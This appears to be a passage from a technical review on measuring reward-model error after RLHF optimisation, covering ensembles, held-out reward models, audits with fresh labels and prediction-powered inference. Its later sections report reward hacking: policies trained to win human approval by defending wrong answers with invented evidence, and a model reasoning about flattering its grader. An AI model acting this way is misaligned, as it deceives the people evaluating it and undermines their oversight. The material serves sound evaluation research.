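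Distance from the reward models' training data and ensemble disagreement can move in opposite directions. Sahoo and colleagues trained three versions of a policy with increasingly strong penalties for leaving a reference policy, then optimised each against an ensemble of three reward models. The versions with stronger penalties gave responses closer to the training data, but average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. They report that reward hacking also increased with the penalty, which would favour disagreement as the better signal. This evidence is weak because, with only three versions, a perfect ordering arises by chance one time in six. Their measure of hacking, the normalised score minus the normalised true reward, was also negative for most of the training, meaning that the normalised true reward was higher than the normalised score.

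### A second reward model trained on separate data

A developer can also split the labelled comparisons in half, train one reward model on each half, and optimise the policy against only the first. Once the scores are on a common scale, the gap between the two models' average scores on the policy's outputs is

E_π[r̂₁] − E_π[r̂₂] = E_π[e₁] − E_π[e₂].

The gap equals the first model's mean error if the second model's mean error is zero. As with sample splitting, training the two models on separate data makes that condition more plausible, as long as the second model is not used to train the policy or select its checkpoint. However, each model then has only half as many labels to learn from.

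Even a second reward model trained on the same data can expose some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against one reward model did not improve the reward measured by another trained on the same data. They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many reward functions fit the same comparisons but diverge on new outputs.

The gap between the two models' scores leaves out any error they share. In the normal example with half the error variance shared, the responses selected by best-of-64 against the first model average 3.31 on that model and 2.49 on the second, and their true reward is 1.66. The gap of 0.83 is half of the first model's true error. If the models shared 90% of the error variance, the gap would be only a tenth of the error. A gap is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the first model is accurate, because a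 developer can't tell from the scores how much error the models share. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a second model trained on a separate sample of thumbs-up ratings would probably have favoured flattery too.

Random errors in the second model cause a different problem when a developer uses it to measure how much error several judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that noise with variance τ² in the second model adds τ² to the variance of every judge's apparent error and to the covariance between every pair, so it looks the same as an error that all the judges share. Their estimate that four judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones relies on a held-out model, so it may understate the judges' independence.

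Two held-out models solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges'. But Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, whether the policy seems to have improved could therefore depend on which held-out model is used. Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper bound on the error from two quality measures, one of which checks the answers exactly. With 80 pairs of responses, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

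### Keeping the policy where the reward model was trained

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid unfamiliar outputs instead of estimating the error on them. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. A token is unsupported if its predicted probability is below a small threshold (0.0001 in the main experiments), and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token.

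They tested this signal on optimised outputs, using responses that a policy gave during standard reinforcement learning. They paired each response with the initial policy's response to the same prompt and used a larger reward model as the true reward. Over three runs, the trained reward model picked the better response in 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but in only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so heavier optimisation, rather than the unfamiliar tokens themselves, may explain part of the difference.

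Behaviour-supported policy optimisation changes the value function, which predicts the eventual reward from a partly written response. When the latest token is unsupported, the method sets the training target for this prediction to a fixed value lower than any supported response could earn. The policy therefore learns to avoid such tokens. In theory, this does not affect the values of supported tokens once the policy stops using unsupported ones, and training converges to the best policy within the supported region. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the initial policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model can judge well.

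Dai and colleagues compared the behaviour-supported method with standard reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, a cap on the score, and two ensemble methods that used four reward models each. One ensemble subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average score, and the other used the lowest score. With reward models of three sizes, the behaviour-supported method reached the highest true reward and did not decline later, as most of the alternatives did. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, its final policy beat the initial one in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for the lowest-score ensemble and 46.8% for standard training.

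Keeping the policy within the supported region doesn't remove the reward model's errors there. The reward model was still wrong about roughly a quarter of the supported pairs, and Dai and colleagues assume that it is well trained. If C in the running example were a single token, its base probability of 0.001 would be ten times the threshold, and the method would let the policy shift to it. Small changes also compound over a long response. If a policy always chooses a token with a 1% base probability at ten points in a response, it never uses an unsupported token, but these choices alone give the response an importance weight of 10²⁰. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all.

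### Ranking suspicious outputs and measuring the error

All these signals are better suited to ranking outputs by how suspect they are than to measuring the error. Many evaluations test only the ranking. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its method with 14 others by evaluating the reward model on the half of the test samples to which each method assigns the lowest uncertainty. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the same samples in that half, so a method can do well on this test and still be wrong about the size of every error.

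Uncertainty estimates also usually don't indicate whether a reward model's score is too high or too low. If the scores of several reward models have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average might be off by about that much in either direction, or by more if the models share an error. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by subtracting 0.3. Penalising uncertain responses during training doesn't require knowing the direction of the error, but the developer still has to choose the size of the penalty. The penalty also tends to steer the policy towards errors that all the models share, so disagreement may become less informative as training continues.

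Labels can supply the missing scale. Split conformal prediction, one of the 14 methods, uses, say, the 90th percentile of the errors on held-out labelled responses as the margin of error for new ones. This guarantees that 90% of true rewards will fall within the margin if the new responses come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In the running example, the margin would be zero, which would be right for 99.9% of the base policy's responses but only half of the optimised policy's. A weighted version of the method corrects for a shift in distribution, but it relies on importance weights, so it has the same problems with overlap.

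A ranking can still help a developer decide which responses to label first, but labels on the suspicious responses don't measure the reward model's error on the rest. Suppose a signal flags 5% of a policy's responses, and labels show that the reward model overrates 40% of these by 0.9. These overratings add 0.018 to the mean error. If the reward model also overrates 2.5% of the unflagged responses by the same amount, those add another 0.021, more than half of the total.

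## How should fresh labels on the policy's own outputs be spent?

An audit is the most direct way to measure the reward model's error on a policy's outputs. The developer draws a random sample of those outputs, pays for a trusted label on each, and averages the errors. In the running example, ten fresh outputs will all omit response C with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, whereas 500 labeled responses from the base policy will all omit it with probability 0.61. An audit needs no log-probabilities or overlap with old data, and its main constraint is the price of the labels. The residual test that detected the unhelpful policy in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark was a small audit.

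### What a random sample buys

If the errors have a standard deviation of s under the policy, the average of n of them has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.3 and 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.0095, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.019 to either side of the average. The policy's distance from the base policy doesn't appear in the formula. In the running example, s is 0.45, so 100 fresh labels give a standard error of 0.045. Matching that by reweighting would take about 25,000 old labels.

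Label noise that averages zero adds variance but no bias. Rating 1,000 outputs once is better than rating 500 twice, because a second rating of the same output reduces only label noise. With comparison labels, the developer can pair each of the policy's responses with one from the base policy and check the reward model's predicted win-rate against the annotators' verdicts. A thousand comparisons estimate the true win-rate with a standard error of at most 0.016.

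The number of labels needed rises quickly with the precision required. For pass-or-fail labels, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives that number as θ(1 − θ)/τ², where θ is the true pass rate and τ is the target standard error. If 90% of outputs pass, a standard error of 0.01 takes 900 labels and one of 0.001 takes 90,000.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. If 1,000 labels turn up no failures, the true rate could be near 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 labels with no failures.

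These figures assume that the labels are independent. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) found that 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time in television news data, where units from the same cluster resembled one another. In an audit, several responses to one prompt or several turns of one conversation form a cluster. Suppose a developer labels ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 labels then give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Labeling one response to each of 1,000 prompts avoids the problem.

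### A cheap second grader

The reward model can score many outputs with little compute, so the policy's predicted performance can be estimated almost exactly. Nearly all the uncertainty about the mean error therefore comes from the estimate of true performance.

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate with a cheap second grader, such as another language model, that gives each output a score f. The developer collects trusted labels for n outputs and only the grader's scores for N others, then estimates true performance as

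(λ/N) Σ f(xⱼ, yⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [r*(xᵢ, yᵢ) − λ f(xᵢ, yᵢ)].

The left sum is over the unlabelled outputs and the right sum is over the labelled ones. If the labelled outputs happen to be unusually good, the grader's scores for them will tend to be high too, and the formula subtracts the excess. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. The terms in f cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the grader is. With λ = 1, this is the doubly robust estimate with every importance weight equal to one, because the labels now come from the target policy.

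With the best choice of λ, the variance for independent labels is

(Var(r*)/n) · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true reward on the policy's outputs. With unlimited cheap scores, a correlation of 0.5 makes 1,000 labels worth about 1,330. A correlation of 0.7 makes them worth about 1,960, and 0.9 about 5,260.

The reward model can serve as the grader. Setting f = r̂ and λ = 1 gives the same result as averaging the errors directly, which is a poor choice once a policy has exploited the reward model. In the running example, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 under the optimised policy, while the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the average label from the predicted performance of 0.80 therefore estimates the mean error with little more than half the standard error of averaging the errors.

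In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the labels. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this tuning, proves that in large samples the resulting estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this can fail in small samples. For normally distributed data and a grader whose scores are unrelated to the true reward, tuning on 50 labels raises the variance by only 2% or 4% compared with using the labels alone, depending on the version of the method.

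A more serious limit applies to the most capable policies. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if scores are right-or-wrong and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half. In their experiments on two benchmarks, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. They also show that a judge that agrees with trusted labels 90% of the time can still overstate a model's score by 0.1, so agreement is a poor guide to bias.

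*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* considers another use of a cheap grader, measuring its error rates and using them to correct its verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and accepts 78% of a policy's answers. The share of right answers is (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. Measuring the two rates requires labelled examples of both right and wrong answers, which may take extra screening to find. The rates also have to come from the new policy's outputs. If optimisation has raised the verifier's acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, the same 78% acceptance rate means only 69% of the answers are right.

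### Labelling suspicious outputs more often

In a stratified audit, the developer uses a signal such as ensemble disagreement to divide the outputs into groups, chooses how many to label in each, and weights each group's average error by its share of the outputs. In the earlier case, a signal flags 5% of outputs, and the reward model overrates 40% of the flagged outputs and 2.5% of the rest by 0.9. The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of the outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors.

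| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 (simple random sample) | About 950 | 0.0058 |
| 142 (best split) | 858 | 0.0049 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.0061 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.0134 |

With the best split, 1,000 labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 random ones. Spending half the budget on flagged outputs is worse than ignoring the signal, because most of the uncertainty is in the much larger unflagged group. The developer has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot sample.

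A finer version gives every output its own probability p of receiving a label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimate true performance from T outputs as

(1/T) Σ [fₜ + (ξₜ/pₜ)(r*ₜ − fₜ)],

where ξ is 1 if the developer buys a label for the output and 0 otherwise. An output with a 10% chance of a label counts ten times if it gets one. This is importance weighting again, but the developer sets the probabilities and so knows them exactly. A minimum of 0.05 would keep every weight at or below 20. Setting p to zero for outputs that look safe would recreate the problem of missing support. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best p is proportional to the grader's expected root-mean-square error on that kind of output, up to a threshold above which every output gets a label.

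One test of this method used comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. The trusted label was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap grader was a small model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts. The method reached a root-mean-square error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that trusted labels alone would need. Its settings came from comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when the settings were learned from 200 initial labels instead.

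Most of the benefit on this dataset came from having a cheap grader at all. Choosing outputs by estimated uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the uncertainty estimates varied little and were not very accurate. Choosing them by the grader's actual errors, which are unknown in practice, did considerably better on some datasets. The trusted labels here also came from a language model, which the cheap grader had learned to imitate, so a cheap grader may predict human experts' labels less accurately.

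### Splitting the budget between scores and labels

Even cheap scores cost something. Suppose a developer scores n outputs at a cost of c_S each and buys trusted labels for m of them at c_Y each, and the variance of the estimate is a/n + b/m. At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it goes on scores or labels, which gives the square-root rule:

m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) · √(b/a).

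If labels become 100 times more expensive relative to scores, the developer should cut the share of outputs it labels to a tenth of what it was, not a hundredth. When the calculated share exceeds one, every scored output should get a label.

Landesberg and Narayan derive the rule and apply it to their own benchmark, where a judge score cost about a sixteenth as much as a trusted label. With 1,000 scored prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from having so few labels. The rule recommends labelling about 17% of the prompts instead of 5%, which on the same budget means about 490 prompts and 83 labels and would lower the variance by a quarter. To check a split, they compare the share of the variance due to labels with the share of the budget spent on them, which are equal at the best split. In the original split, labels accounted for about 44% of spending but 90% of the variance,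 so the developer should buy more labels and fewer scores.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule for random labelling has the same form, with b equal to the grader's mean squared error and a equal to the variance of the true reward minus b. If b is 20% of that variance and a score costs 1% as much as a label, it is best to label one output in 20, which gives the same precision as labels alone for 29% of the cost. With the same b, if a score costs a sixteenth as much as a label, the best rate is one in eight and the cost is 45%. If b is close to the variance of the true reward or above it, the grader is not worth paying for.

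The best split between labels and scores changes when one set of labels serves several policies. Landesberg and Narayan show that with P policies, the best number of labels per prompt rises by a factor of √P, because the policies share the labels but each needs its own scores. This assumes that a correction learned on one policy's outputs holds for the others, so a policy that has been exploiting the reward model needs its own labels.

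### Combining old and new labels

Fresh labels also make old ones safer to use. Suppose a share α of the labels comes from the target policy π and the rest from the labelling policy μ. The combined sample follows the mixture απ + (1 − α)μ, so the importance weight of a response is

w = π / [απ + (1 − α)μ] ≤ π/(απ) = 1/α.

If a fraction α of the labels is fresh, no weight can exceed 1/α, even for a response that the labelling policy could never produce. With one fresh label in ten, for example, the limit is 10. The coverage coefficient is the average weight under π, so it has the same limit. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is then at least the number of fresh labels.

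With 900 old labels and 100 fresh ones in the running example, C's weight falls from 500 to 9.8 and the coverage coefficient from about 250 to 5.3. The 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 190 fresh ones. The self-normalised estimate from all 1,000 has a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.045 for the 100 fresh labels alone.

The gain depends on how much the old and fresh response distributions overlap. When π has moved far from the old policy and responses are long, nearly every old response gets a weight close to zero and nearly every fresh one a weight close to 1/α, so the estimate is almost the same as the plain average of the fresh labels. The developer can instead use the old labels to train the second grader. This needs no log-probabilities, and it can't bias an estimate that relies on fresh labels for its correction.

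### Labelling during training

A developer who waits until training ends to label the policy's outputs may discover the reward model's errors too late to prevent the damage. Labelling the outputs of intermediate checkpoints catches errors earlier and provides labels from policies closer to the one being evaluated. For example, if a policy finishes 10 nats from the base policy with normally distributed log-weights, the coverage coefficient is 485 million. If the policy moves in a constant direction and the developer labels its outputs at five equal steps of √KL, each checkpoint is only 0.4 nats from the previous one. The coverage coefficient between consecutive checkpoints is about 2.2, so labels from the latest checkpoint are worth almost half as much as fresh ones.

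*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes how developers repeat the whole training loop, with annotators comparing the latest policy's responses before each round. Meta collected comparisons this way for Llama 2 in 2023, and Anthropic had done so for an early version of Claude. This remains normal practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that production RLHF is "rarely a single pass" and that developers keep updating their preference data and reward models.

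*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, annotators labelled new conversations and the team retrained the reward models. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each reward model was trained on every batch up to and including its own month.

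| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on the next batch was never above 62%, and it recovered to at least 72% once that batch was added to the training data. On comparisons from live chats between annotators and the model, the September reward model was right only 50% to 51% of the time on later batches, no better than guessing. The change in policy may explain only part of this, because users and product features also changed over the same months.

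Fresh labels didn't prevent every failure. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses above the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The team now treats a reward-model win-rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning of over-optimisation. These tests used engagement as the true reward, so they could miss a model that holds people's attention in ways that are bad for them.

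Outputs labelled to repair a reward model need not be a fair sample from any policy. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which outputs a developer should label before the final training run. They consider every policy that could result from optimising against a reward close to the current judge's. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescale these values to sum to one, and they call the resulting distribution the envelope. To sample from it, a developer optimises a trial policy against the current judge, draws outputs from that policy, and keeps the less likely ones more often.

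One experiment tested this on trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

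The test exaggerates the number of labels needed, because each label corrected the judge on only one answer to one question, whereas a real reward model would generalise from some of its corrections. In a second experiment, on clinical notes, another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions using eight labelled notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the labelled notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A language model supplied the labels in place of physicians.

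Alternating between reward model and policy updates can also make better use of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that this approach outperformed training on a fixed set of comparisons, although a simulator provided the preference labels. It also reports that earlier such algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, so frequent fresh labels don't guarantee stable training.

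### When an audit stops being valid

An audit describes the policy at one point in training, and further training changes that policy. If an audit finds that some failure occurs at a rate of exactly 1%, training that moves the policy by only another 0.02 nats could raise that rate to about 3.6%. The developer may use the audit's labels to retrain the reward model or, as Moya and colleagues do, to correct the policy's training. Either way, the developer needs new labels to measure the result. A series of small audits at successive checkpoints is therefore often more useful than one large audit in the middle of training.

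Like replay, auditing an agent on live systems can cause the harm that the developer wants to measure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in every 1,000 episodes, the developer has to run about 3,000 episodes, which will include three failures on average. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the audit has to use a sandbox or simulated tools. Meta limited exposure by giving each new chat model to about 10% of traffic at first, but those users still bore the risk.

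### When the trusted labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the trusted label as the true reward. Optimisation can make this assumption false, because a policy that learns to score well on a reward model trained on human judgements may also learn to get high ratings from the humans who check its outputs, even when those outputs are poor.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, whose answers they could check independently. Evaluators had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were right, but raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer to a passage question.

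| Reward model used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming problems, evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after training. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

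Errors of this kind can make an audit show progress when there is none. Suppose a reward model approves every answer and half of the answers are wrong, so its mean error is 0.5. If evaluators recognise every right answer but also accept 41% of wrong ones, the measured error is 0.30. If training raises that share to 65%, the measured error falls to about 0.17, although the true error hasn't changed.

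The models in these experiments had about seven billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the figures may not carry over to current models or to careful expert review. Some later evidence suggests that stronger models also take their graders into account. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discusses a frontier-scale model trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers flagged "grader sycophancy" in the model's reasoning in 27% of episodes. This shows that the model reasoned about pleasing its grader, but not that it deceived human evaluators.

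Giving evaluators an AI assistant can make their judgments less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two cases in which all three unassisted raters were right and all three assisted raters were wrong. In one, raters judged whether a trading agent had deceived its manager, and the assistant gave an argument for each answer. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often assistance does harm.

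Agreement among several raters is only a partial check on whether a label is correct. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of chat responses. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one annotator's labels, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Unanimous labels therefore made real improvement easier to see. But they leave out the most contested pairs, and three hurried annotators can all miss the same error, such as an invented quotation.

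A developer can measure the raters' own errors with a second tier of labels. For example, fast raters could label 1,000 outputs, and experts with no time limit could label a random 100 of them. The developer can then apply prediction-powered inference, using the fast raters' labels as the predictions and the expert labels to correct their average bias, including any bias that optimisation has introduced. The corrected estimate will still contain any errors the experts make. If the policy can mislead the experts too, the audit will still understate the error, and the labels will not show that it has.
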